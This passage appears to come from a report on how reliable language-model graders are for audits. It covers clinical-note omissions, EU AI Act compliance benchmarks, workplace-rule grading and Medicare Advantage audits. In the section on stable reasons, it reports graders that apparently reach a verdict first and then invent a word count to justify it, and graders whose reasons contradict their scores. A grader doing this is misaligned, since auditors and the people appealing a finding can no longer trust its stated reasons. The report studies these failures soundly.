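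The team therefore had a model correct the notes, then made a copy of each corrected note with a single error. This produced 500 pairs. In 298 of them the flawed copy was missing a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. The main tests used 495 of the pairs.

Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. In the team's checks, 44% of attempts to completely remove a fact failed. The set therefore includes some notes that keep a fragment of the fact and others that still state it in full under another heading.

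### Agreeing on which omissions matter

Leaving out a drug allergy is worse than leaving out the patient's occupation, but models disagree about how important some details are. Two successive models from one family graded 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, and their grades agreed only weakly (kappa 0.18). Much of the disagreement came from one model rating details as more important than the other did. It graded as critical 37 of 52 details that the other graded as supporting.

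Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric for grading errors. An error is critical if it could lead a competent clinician to act differently, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one. Two models graded 683 details using this rubric, and the agreement between them had a kappa of 0.66.

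The rubric may not account for all of that rise. According to the paper, the second pair of graders came from two different model families, and the set of details had also changed. Kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56 on the original, harder set-up, which compared matching details from separately written fact lists. The easier set-up therefore explains only part of the improvement.

Higher agreement between models also doesn't mean higher agreement with people. In Essen, written rules for scoring failed to increase agreement with people. There is a little evidence that this rubric works for people as well. A clinician with no other role in the study used it to grade 12 errors from the scribe notes, matching the models' grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

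### Ranking a pair and flagging a single note

The team measured the graders in two ways. One was a ranking test, in which a grader marks the two notes in a pair separately. It earns one point if it gives the flawed note the lower mark and half a point for a tie, so random guessing would average 0.5. In pairs where the flawed note left out a fact, the best of the eight designs marked that note lower 43% of the time and tied 41% of the time, for a score of about 0.63 (0.43 + 0.41/2). In the remaining 16% of pairs, it gave the flawed note the higher mark.

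The other test is closer to an audit because the grader sees one note and must flag it or pass it. A hospital has no complete version of the note for comparison, and a grader can rank pairs correctly but still be useless on single notes. Suppose it gives a flawed note 8.4 and the complete version 8.8, but gives a complete note from another consultation 8.2. Any threshold that flags the flawed note also flags the complete note from the other consultation.

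The eight designs combined three choices: whether the prompt asked about accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether the grader gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it ran once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT model.

| Prompt asks about | Answer | Runs | Ranking, added or altered facts | Ranking, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
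|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
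| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was much better at ranking notes with added or altered facts (0.79 to 0.94) than notes with omissions (0.50 to 0.63). Four designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising, but the four that had one still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

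Fox and colleagues call detection on single notes usable if the grader flags no more than 10% of clean notes and flags notes with omissions more often than chance would explain. None of the eight designs met that standard. The last design in the table came closest to a useful balance but still missed more than 90% of omissions.

### Changes that only moved the threshold

A grader can catch more omissions by lowering its threshold and flagging more notes of every kind. Better detection means catching more omissions at the same false-alarm rate, so the number of omissions caught isn't enough on its own to show that detection has improved.

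Most of the changes in the table shifted the grader's threshold for flagging an omission. Adding completeness to the single-run yes-or-no prompt raised the share of omissions caught from 9.6% to 40.3%, but also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score instead of a verdict lowered both rates. Combining eight runs changed both rates little and raised the ranking score by only 0.04 on average.

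One change of wording did slightly better. The team also tested a grader that its company uses, whose prompt included the instruction "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction reduced detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1% with all three prompts. This was a real gain, but the grader still missed about three quarters of the omissions and raised too many false alarms to count as usable.

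The team then tried automated prompt optimisation with a program called GEPA. It runs a prompt on training examples, uses a description of the mistakes to rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. One optimised prompt gained 5.2 points in ranking on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones. Another, from an earlier search, flagged 9.1% of clean notes during development and 21.9% afterwards. Anyone who calibrates a prompt on a few dozen records could easily mistake this kind of luck for progress.

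These failures occurred partly because the team had the model answer without reasoning first. When it could reason at length, its ranking score on omissions with the plain completeness prompt rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always does some reasoning, flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and only 2.1% of clean ones when given the single-run completeness prompt that asks for a score. That result is usable by the team's own standard and required no special method. But Gemini's ranking score was still lower for omissions (0.68) than for added or altered facts (0.96), so the weakness is not limited to one model.

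### Listing the facts and checking each one

"Is anything missing?" is an open question, and a grader has no particular text to examine in answering it. Fox and colleagues got better results by turning it into a series of closed questions. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. There are about 39 per consultation.
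2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the remaining ones with the severity rubric.
3. The grader checks the note for each fact and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. A model takes a second look at the facts marked absent, in case the note does contain them.
5. Ordinary software flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

If one fact from a consultation were "the patient is allergic to clindamycin", the grader would have to find that allergy in the note or mark it absent. A reviewer who saw it marked absent would know to check the note for that allergy.

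On the 47 new consultations, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts to flag notes that contained a low share of the facts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A single omission is hard to detect from that share because one missing fact among 38 lowers it by less than three percentage points, and complete notes vary by about as much.

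The list of facts provides only part of the benefit. When the team gave the list to an ordinary grader and asked for a single score, its ranking score rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79.

The second version of the repair used a prompt from the prompt optimiser that told the grader to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The prompt had performed poorly because the model had no room to carry out the instruction. With a large reasoning allowance, it became the best detector in the study. The grader scored each note out of 10, and the team flagged any note that scored below 10 on at least two of three runs.

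On the full set, the pipeline caught 24.6% of omissions with a 2.7% false alarm rate, and the single prompt caught 36.9% with a 6.2% rate. If a hospital checked 1,000 notes, 200 of which lacked an important fact, the pipeline would flag about 49 of the incomplete notes and 22 of the complete ones. The single prompt would flag about 74 incomplete notes and 50 complete ones. Both would miss well over half of the incomplete notes. They did better on critical omissions, of which the pipeline caught 40% and the single prompt 59%.

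The single prompt also costs less, about 5 cents per note compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it outputs only a number, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact. The pipeline's severity grades may be too harsh. A physician who regraded ten of the facts it had flagged as critical agreed on only one at first, and on six after reconsidering the context.

The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes in which a fact removed from one place still appeared elsewhere, and the single prompt flagged four. If the audit rule requires the fact in a particular section, the unflagged notes are missed violations, but if the rule accepts the fact anywhere in the record, the grader was right to pass them.

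The pipeline is poor at noticing extra or invented facts because it checks only whether listed facts are absent. Its ranking score for added or altered facts was 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt. A hospital using the pipeline would need a separate grader to check accuracy.

### Who ran the study

Fox and colleagues did the work at Composo, and they disclose that they build evaluation tools commercially. They designed the pipeline they recommend, and it resembles the method they used to build the test. Both list facts from a transcript and use some of the same models, which could have given the pipeline an advantage.

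The team's best answer to this objection is a second fact-checking method with different prompts, which ranked omissions about as well as the pipeline. A physician also reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary grader disagreed. The physician sided with the pipeline every time, but was one of the paper's authors. Nobody outside the team has judged whether clinicians would object to the planted omissions.

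However, the paper reports results unfavorable to the company. The company's production grader scored 0.52 on omissions, and a single prompt caught more of them than the pipeline at a tenth of the price. The team has released the pairs, prompts and verdicts, so others can repeat the tests.

### Thresholds on real scribe notes

The constructed notes are unusually tidy because each has one planted gap in an otherwise complete text. The team therefore also ran three graders on 261 notes written by commercial scribes, keeping the graders' thresholds unchanged. In the earlier count of scribe errors, 87 of these notes had a confirmed omission and the other 174 had no detected errors.

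| Grader | Omissions caught, constructed notes | False alarms, constructed notes | Omissions caught, scribe notes | False alarms, scribe notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose, but so did false alarms, to levels that few hospitals would accept. Real notes leave out more. The pipeline judged 2.0 facts absent per scribe note, compared with 1.1 in the constructed set. The single prompt's threshold depended on complete notes scoring exactly 10, but only 56% of the supposedly clean scribe notes did. The prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a threshold that suits one product may not suit another.

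Lowering the threshold to flag only scores below 8 gave the single prompt a detection rate of 32.2% and a false alarm rate of 5.2%. That is better than the ordinary grader, but the team chose the new threshold on the same notes, so the prompt would probably do a little worse on other notes. The team did not adjust the pipeline's threshold.

Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions, because "clean" only means that the earlier review found nothing, and that review was strict about confirming errors. When Fox and colleagues repeated part of it with the same model and a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A false-alarm rate on real notes therefore depends heavily on how the reference standard treats minor faults.

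### Physicians and chatbot answers

People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The two repaired graders are in the same range for omissions, but the model graders seem to differ from the physicians in the gap between their detection rates for omissions and factual errors.

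The comparison is loose, because the physicians read short messages and had no transcript. In other studies the paper cites, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, and radiologists noticed an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports. No human has reviewed the 500 pairs, so nobody knows whether physicians would do better than the graders on them.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) reached similar conclusions about a different task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, they had three models judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a grader rates a random incomplete answer worse than a random complete one. Excluding one set-up with a circular reference standard, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the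 incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

Worked examples and more explicit instructions made the models flag many more answers. DeLucia and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the models' threshold for flagging, which is mostly right, but their results vary more than they suggest. On one dataset, these prompt changes raised AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama 3.3 and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini.

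Even when a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they identified the same omission only 24.6% of the time and entirely different ones 30.2% of the time. These percentages are approximate because another model judged whether the omissions matched. In one case about weightlifting in pregnancy, the clinician flagged a missing warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the model flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising. An agreement statistic would count this case as a success, but someone who corrected the answer using the model's explanation would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

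This study also shows that checking facts one by one with closed questions helps only if they are the right questions. On a set of questions about mental health and pregnancy, the models wrote their own checklist for each question and then applied it. Their AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. A grader with a transcript can see which facts to look for, but here the models had to decide what a good answer would contain.

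### From transcripts to claims

A claim auditor usually has no transcript of the visit, but can find most documentation failures without one by checking the note for what the billing rule requires. For a visit billed as 99214 based on two stable chronic illnesses and prescription drug management, the grader can check whether the note documents each illness and the management of the drug. If one is missing, the claim may fail even if the physician did the work.

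Claim audits are therefore well suited to fact-by-fact checking, and the scribe experiments show the risk of simply asking a grader whether the documentation is sufficient. They also suggest combining the answers about each fact as the rule requires rather than averaging them, because a note that meets nine of ten requirements has a high average but fails if the tenth is mandatory.

The detection rates from those experiments don't apply to claim audits, because the graders had to work out which of dozens of facts belonged in the note, and a claim audit may involve only a handful of fixed requirements. Checking fixed requirements should be easier, but the abstractors in Ontario had a fixed form and still credited clinics with some asthma education that the reference abstractor did not find. A model could make the same mistake by treating a related remark as the required entry.

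Some billing rules don't supply a usable checklist. To judge medical necessity, one of Medicare's error categories, the reviewer must decide what the patient's condition called for. A model that writes its own checklist for that decision faces much the same situation as the chatbot graders.

Without a transcript, an auditor also can't tell whether the note describes what happened. Fox and colleagues report that two of the three commercial scribes recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A grader that checks only for required entries would give credit for an invented entry, and the claim could pass as a result.

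## Model graders checking AI systems against the EU AI Act and workplace instructions

Billing rules specify fairly exactly what a note must contain. The EU AI Act is much vaguer. For example, it calls for representative training data but sets no figure for how representative the data must be. A company's instructions to its own AI application can be exact, such as a 200-word limit, or vague, such as a request for a constructive tone. Researchers have tested model graders on both the Act and workplace instructions.

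### Documents with planned violations

Before a company sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, such as one that filters job applications or scores borrowers, it must assess whether the system complies with the EU AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that an assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500.

To test how well language models could do this work, the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, because companies rarely publish the real documentation that assessors read. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The model first described a system, then planned how the system would break the article (or comply with it, in a third of cases), and then wrote documentation that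 fitted the plan without mentioning it.

One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, a system that predicts road hazards. It was deliberately given a fault, which is that most of its training data came from wealthy central districts. In the documentation, the fictional developer discloses that outlying areas have about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and that the system's risk scores there were 17% too low on average. The developer corrected part of the problem and put a warning in the manual. A grader has to decide whether the partial correction and the warning are enough.

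Two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student scored the excerpts. Three of the six independently read each excerpt, rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and explained the rating. SafeRoute received a 2 and two 3s. The annotator who gave the 2 chose it over a 1 because the article on data has few clear-cut requirements.

### Two annotators who leaned in opposite directions

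Krippendorff's alpha for the six annotators was 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from two of them, one who leaned 0.917 points low and another who leaned 0.600 points high. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept everyone's scores in the analysis because dropping people after seeing their answers would have made the panel look more reliable than it was.

A company could therefore expect a score about 1.5 points lower from the harsh annotator than from the lenient one, even though both had attended the same training session. The gap could be wider in single cases, such as risk management for one credit-scoring system, where the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

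This is partly because the law was unsettled. The benchmark reflects the Act as of September 2025, when courts had not yet interpreted it and standards bodies were still writing the accompanying technical standards. The median of three scores is a reasonable reference standard, but a court could later disagree with it.

### Ten models against the median annotator

The models received the same excerpts, system descriptions and articles as the annotators, with nearly the same instructions. The annotators could also look things up, which the models could not. This is how the models' scores compared with the median of the three human scores:

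| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference | Scored too high | Scored too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
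| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and differed from it by more than a point on only 7. It gave SafeRoute a 3 for much the same reason as the annotators did: the developer had documented the gaps in its data but hadn't closed them.

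Its kappa of 0.863 does not show that it beat the annotators, whose alpha was 0.651, because it was compared with their median score, which is easier to match than a single person's. The team also ran a fairer test of whether a model's scores were closer to the other annotators' scores than the replaced annotator's scores were. On 60 excerpts with three annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none. If the three included either of the annotators with a strong lean, that person would have been easy to beat.

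An audit also needs a pass-or-fail verdict, and Marino and colleagues counted a score of 4 or 5 as compliant. On that basis, o3-mini had an F1 of 0.736. They do not report how often the models passed noncompliant excerpts, but 43% of the individual human scores were 4 or 5, so perhaps 50 of the excerpts had a median human score that high. If so, o3-mini passed about half of the excerpts that the annotators would have failed. By the same rough calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about nine wrong verdicts, counting both wrongly passed and wrongly failed excerpts.

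### Telling a lenient grader to be harsh

An obvious remedy for leniency is to ask for stricter scores. The standard prompt told models to be "rigorous but fair", and the team also tried GPT-4o with a prompt that asked for critical scores that were "harsh but fair". Two further versions left out the instruction on tone or the text of the Act:

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference | Average error |
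|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| No instruction on tone | 0.759 | 0.842 | +0.492 | 0.575 |
| Harsh | 0.722 | 0.791 | +0.125 | 0.642 |
| Standard, without the text of the Act | 0.654 | 0.752 | +0.583 | 0.717 |

The harsh prompt removed nearly three quarters of the leniency, but every other measure got worse. The last two columns show why. The average difference lets high and low scores cancel out, while the average error counts both, so:

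total points too high = 120 × (average error + average difference) / 2

With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's scores were 61 points too high in total and 6 points too low. With the harsh prompt, they were 46 points too high and 31 points too low. The net excess fell by 40 points, but only 15 of those came from less overscoring, and the other 25 came from more underscoring. A hospital or regulator that tracked only the average error would think it had nearly fixed the grader, even though the harsh prompt had mostly added false alarms to the existing misses.

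Raising the pass mark might work better. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so its main fault was scoring everything too high. Even o3-mini, which had the lowest kappa of the ten, ranked them slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4 did. A higher pass mark would correct some of the leniency without changing the ranking, but it can't separate a good document from a bad one if both score 5. The evaluator would also have to check the new mark on other documents.

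Removing the text of the Act reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators more than the harsh prompt did, but agreement was still moderate when the model had only the article number. GPT-4o may have learned the Act in training, or it may partly have been grading how thorough the documentation seemed. The second possibility is worrying in an audit because a well-written account of a non-compliant system would score too high.

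Extra training on legal text did not make up for a weaker model. Saul-7B and Saul-54B, two open models trained this way, had kappas of 0.183 and 0.596, lower than those of all ten general models.

### Faults that the documents admit

The annotators found the excerpts realistic, with a median plausibility of 4 out of 5. But the excerpts are probably easier to audit than real documentation, because GPT-4.1 mini wrote the non-compliant ones to contain a particular fault and had to include the facts needed to assess it. For example, SafeRoute's documentation contains figures that count against it, which a real developer might never have measured or might have left out.

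The instructions for planning violations also ruled out lies and missing details, so the benchmark does not test whether a grader notices omissions. The graders of clinical notes did worst at this.

Real assessments also involve more than one document. Compliance experts told the team that assessors ask for further material and talk to lawyers and technical staff. Marino and colleagues also raise the risk that developers who know a model will read their documentation could write it to suit the model.

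### The same verdict for different reasons

Workplace instructions are narrower than the EU AI Act, and Shergadwala mainly asked whether a grader would give the same text the same grade each time. The two simulated applications wrote performance reviews and "career vision statements" for 80 invented employees. Four models each produced a text for every employee, and the same four then graded all 320 texts 90 times. The graders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small version of DeepSeek R1, all run at the setting meant to make their output as repeatable as possible.

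Comparing verdicts is easy, but two justifications can use different words for the same reason. Shergadwala dealt with this in three steps:

1. A program extracted the core of each justification. For a counting rule this was the number, for a rule about wording it was usually the quoted phrase, and for a rule about style it was the assertion without its filler words.
2. A small language model converted each extract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program grouped extracts with nearly identical vectors. The threshold was strict enough to put "155" and "156" in different groups.
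3. The size of the largest group, as a share of all runs, gave the stability of the reason.

The results varied widely between rules:

| Rule | Same verdict | Same reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review has no more than 200 words | 99.57% | 19.38% |
| Vision statement has no more than 500 words | 99.99% | 29.84% |
| Vision statement feels "action-oriented" | 100% | 35.24% |
| Review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | 100% | 46.52% |
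| Output contains exactly two named fields | 100% | 71.90% |
| Review quotes at least two project examples | 100% | 95.87% |
| Advice on growth opens with a set phrase | 99.77% | 99.21% |

A text has only one correct word count, so if the most common count appears in 19% of runs, at least 81% of the counts must be wrong, assuming the program extracted the right number. Counting words is hard for models because they process text in tokens, chunks that often don't match whole words.

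Shergadwala suspects that the graders reached a verdict first and then made up a count to support it. Alternatively, the graders may have miscounted by too little to change the verdict. For example, a 150-word review passes whether the grader counts 140 words or 165. In that case, verdicts would become unstable near the word limit. Comparing each count with the text's true length would help show which explanation is right.

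For rules about style, a grader can change its reason without making an error. It may be right to cite "transform" as an action-oriented word on one run and "lead" on the next. The measure also depends on the number of runs. For the 200-word rule, it was 33% over five runs, partly because the largest group always holds at least a fifth of the runs.

A repeated verdict can also be wrong. The review application was instructed to focus on observable behaviour rather than personality traits, but one rubric question was whether the summary "accounts for" personality traits, which appears to reverse the rule. Experts had checked the rubric, and the graders still gave the same verdict on every run despite the apparent reversal. A grader that answered yes to every question would have scored perfectly on repeatability, and the study did not compare any verdicts with a person's or with a known answer.

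Verdicts are also less repeatable on some other tasks. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when a model grader chose between two chatbots' answers, an identical rerun changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. That rate may not apply to pass-or-fail verdicts, but an auditor who plans to act on individual verdicts should run the grader several times and decide beforehand what to do if the runs disagree.

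### Why an appeal needs stable reasons

Suppose a grader fails a review for exceeding 200 words and reports a count of 212. The developer counts 188 and appeals. On a second run, the grader fails the review again but reports 207 words. The developer could disprove this count too without changing the verdict. Whoever hears the appeal can't tell which count, if either, the verdict was based on.

When the reason given for a finding stays the same, both sides can check it against the record, and if it is wrong, one check will show it. A company that passes an audit also needs stable reasons, because a regulator who later finds a false count in the file has grounds to doubt every other entry.

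Appeals also put a grader under pressure that most tests leave out. *Jagged Judges* (2026) notes that most model graders probably never face an objection to their verdict, but in an automated appeal the affected party, or another model acting for it, could argue back. A grader that gave in too easily would favour whoever argued longest.

A reason can also be stable but fail to support the verdict. To check for this, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has a second model read the rule, the reason and the verdict and decide whether they fit together. That check would not catch a false word count, because "212 words, so it fails" is logical even if the count is wrong.

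### Leaving countable rules to code

Shergadwala recommends that ordinary software check every rule that can be verified mechanically, such as a word limit, a file format or an exact phrase. Models would judge only what software can't, such as tone or whether a sentence uses the active voice. Software could settle 13 of the 16 rules that the study classed as objective, leaving models to judge active voice, future tense and whether a headline describes a future state. Software would also give the same answer and the same reason every time.

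Software could check 13 of the 16 rules that the study classed as objective. The models would still have to check the other three, which cover active voice, future tense and whether a headline describes a future state.

In a claim audit, a model could find the recorded visit time, and software could then compare it with the 30-minute minimum. UC San Diego's sepsis system and Oracle's coding system already divide the work this way.

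Shergadwala left out conditional rules, such as an instruction that the review discuss future challenges if the employee was ready for promotion, arguing that a grader that sees only the output can't tell whether the condition applied. But the graders' prompt included the instructions with the employee's details filled in, so the graders could probably have checked. The omission matters because many audit rules, such as the sepsis measure's rule on fluids, are conditional.

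Code would help much less with the AI Act. Software can confirm that a system keeps logs, but deciding whether SafeRoute's developer did enough about its unrepresentative data requires judgement.

### The order of the questions

A rubric has to list its questions in some order, and that order can change the answers. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four models small enough to run on a laptop, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They graded 49 exchanges with a chatbot on five regulatory criteria, such as privacy and transparency. Each criterion had four yes-or-no questions, for example whether the response acknowledged its limitations. Dussert asked them in the original order, in reverse and in a mixed order, and measured agreement with the expected answers:

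| Model | Original | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Anyone who tested only the first two orders would have chosen Phi-4 mini, but Gemma did best in the third. The largest changes were on individual criteria. In the mixed order, Phi-4 mini's agreement on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%, and Gemma's on transparency fell from 80% to 55%.

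Each of those 25-point falls amounts to 10 answers out of 40, spread over only ten exchanges. Dussert puts the margin of error on a single figure at 15 to 30 points, and these falls were the largest of 40 changes, so chance probably inflated them. Experts have not yet validated the expected answers.

Mistral's agreement stayed the same on every criterion, whatever the order. This doesn't necessarily show robustness, because a grader that gave almost the same answer to every question would produce the same result. Dussert found that small models tended to answer "compliant" by default under one version of the prompt.

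The models also sometimes gave reasons that contradicted their scores, describing a violation but marking the response as compliant. In a larger set of 864 graded entries per model, Gemma's reasons clearly supported its scores only 69.1% of the time, compared with about 92% for the other three models. These figures are approximate because the word-matching program that compared reasons with scores sometimes misread phrases such as "no unexplained acronyms".

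Adding five worked examples per criterion raised overall agreement by 5 to 12 points for three of the models. Qwen's overall agreement barely changed because a 43.7-point gain on one criterion offset losses on others, including a 30-point drop on human oversight.

Larger models may have the same problem, since they still show order bias when choosing between two texts. Shergadwala's graders also answered a list of questions in one prompt, and the study did not vary the order, so its 99% repeatability might not hold if the questions were reordered. Asking each question in a separate prompt would avoid the problem but require more calls to the model.

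### Results from newer models

The models in the AI Act and workplace studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have done well on a related check of AI output. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether chatbots had refused or assisted with requests for research misconduct, such as fabricating data. Three people judged 1,000 of the same responses. Kappa was 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of people and 0.804 to 0.922 between a model and one person.

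This is good evidence of parity because it compares individuals with individuals on a large sample. But the task is more clear-cut than most audits, because a refusal is usually obvious. Across about 20,500 responses, the two models agreed with each other even more closely (kappa 0.942), which could mean they share some errors that people don't make.

The newer results on legal questions are harder to interpret. *EADC* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 4,435 questions that concealed a compliance risk under Chinese or EU law, for example by splitting an illegal task into harmless-looking steps. GPT-5.5 scored 79.3 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 and three legal experts averaged 72.8. But the experts answered only a 2% sample and could not look anything up. Researchers marked the experts' answers, while a language model marked the other models' answers.

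Spotting a risk in a question is also a different task from auditing a company's documentation. The clearest result is that scores differed widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 49.0 on the same questions, although a Gemini model had come first in the earlier AI Act test.

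## Medicare Advantage audits, where certified coders must decide

When a government uses a model grader to demand money back, someone must be accountable for the decision. CMS gives that responsibility to certified medical coders in its Medicare Advantage audits, one of its largest audit programmes. AI may help the coders read records, but they must make every decision that could lead to a finding of overpayment.

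The programme covers Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Medicare Advantage had 35.8 million members in May 2026, more than half of those eligible, according to a court brief by the insurers' associations America's Health Insurance Plans and Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (2026).

### From diagnosis to payment

Traditional Medicare pays for each service, while in Medicare Advantage the government pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member. Under a process called risk adjustment, the amount is higher for members in poorer health. CMS groups diagnoses into condition categories, and each category adds to the payment. Suppose a diagnosis of chronic lung disease adds $300 a month. Reporting it is worth $3,600 a year to the insurer, whatever care the member receives.

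Insurers therefore gain from reporting more diagnoses. In September 2026 the inspector general reported that two plans, run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare, had often exaggerated their members' health needs. The resulting overpayments came to almost $180 million over two years, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*.

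CMS's own check is the Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audit, which is a claim audit of diagnoses instead of visit codes. It works as follows:

1. CMS picks the members. For payments made in 2020, two predictive models estimate whose risk score would fall most in an audit, and only members whom at least one model ranks in the top quarter are eligible. CMS then samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 of them per contract, as Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) explains.
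2. The insurer has about five months to collect medical records from physicians and hospitals. It may send up to two for each condition under audit.
3. Certified coders read the records and list the diagnoses they support. One valid record is enough to justify the payment.
4. CMS calculates the payment error, which is the money it paid for conditions that no record supported.
5. The insurer has 60 days to appeal the coders' findings, the calculation or both, according to CMS's *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers*, last updated in March 2026.

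Software already influences the result because it selects whose records the coders read. This selection makes the error rate in these samples higher than the rate across a whole plan, whereas traditional Medicare's rate comes from a random sample of claims.

The limit on records affects how often a coder's mistakes change the audit result. CMS used to accept five records per condition. Suppose a coder wrongly rejects 10% of valid records and wrongly accepts 5% of invalid ones, with each mistake independent of the others. If a diagnosis is genuine and every record supports it, the coder would reject all the records in 0.001% of cases with five records and 1% with two. If no record supports the diagnosis, the coder would accept at least one in 23% of cases with five records and 10% with two. The lower limit therefore catches more unsupported diagnoses but wrongly rejects more genuine ones.

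### From 40 coders to 2,000

In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible plan every year and clear the backlog for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. It would use new technology and increase its team of coders from 40 to about 2,000, according to AHA's *CMS to expand audits of MA plans* (2025).

The audit programme was far behind. Ferraina (2026) told insurers in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* that its last significant recovery came from the audit of 2007 payments. Federal estimates put overpayments from unsupported diagnoses at about $17 billion a year. The completed audits of 2011 to 2013 had found overpayment rates of 5% to 8%, but as of January 2026 CMS had not begun to recover that money.

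A rough calculation shows why CMS wanted so many coders. The audits of 2019 payments cover about 550 contracts, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*. If each contract had the maximum sample of 200 members, and each member had three audited conditions with two records per condition, coders would have to read 660,000 records. At 28 minutes each, the time the nursing-home auditors needed per chart, the work would take 40 coders nearly four years, or 2,000 coders about four weeks.

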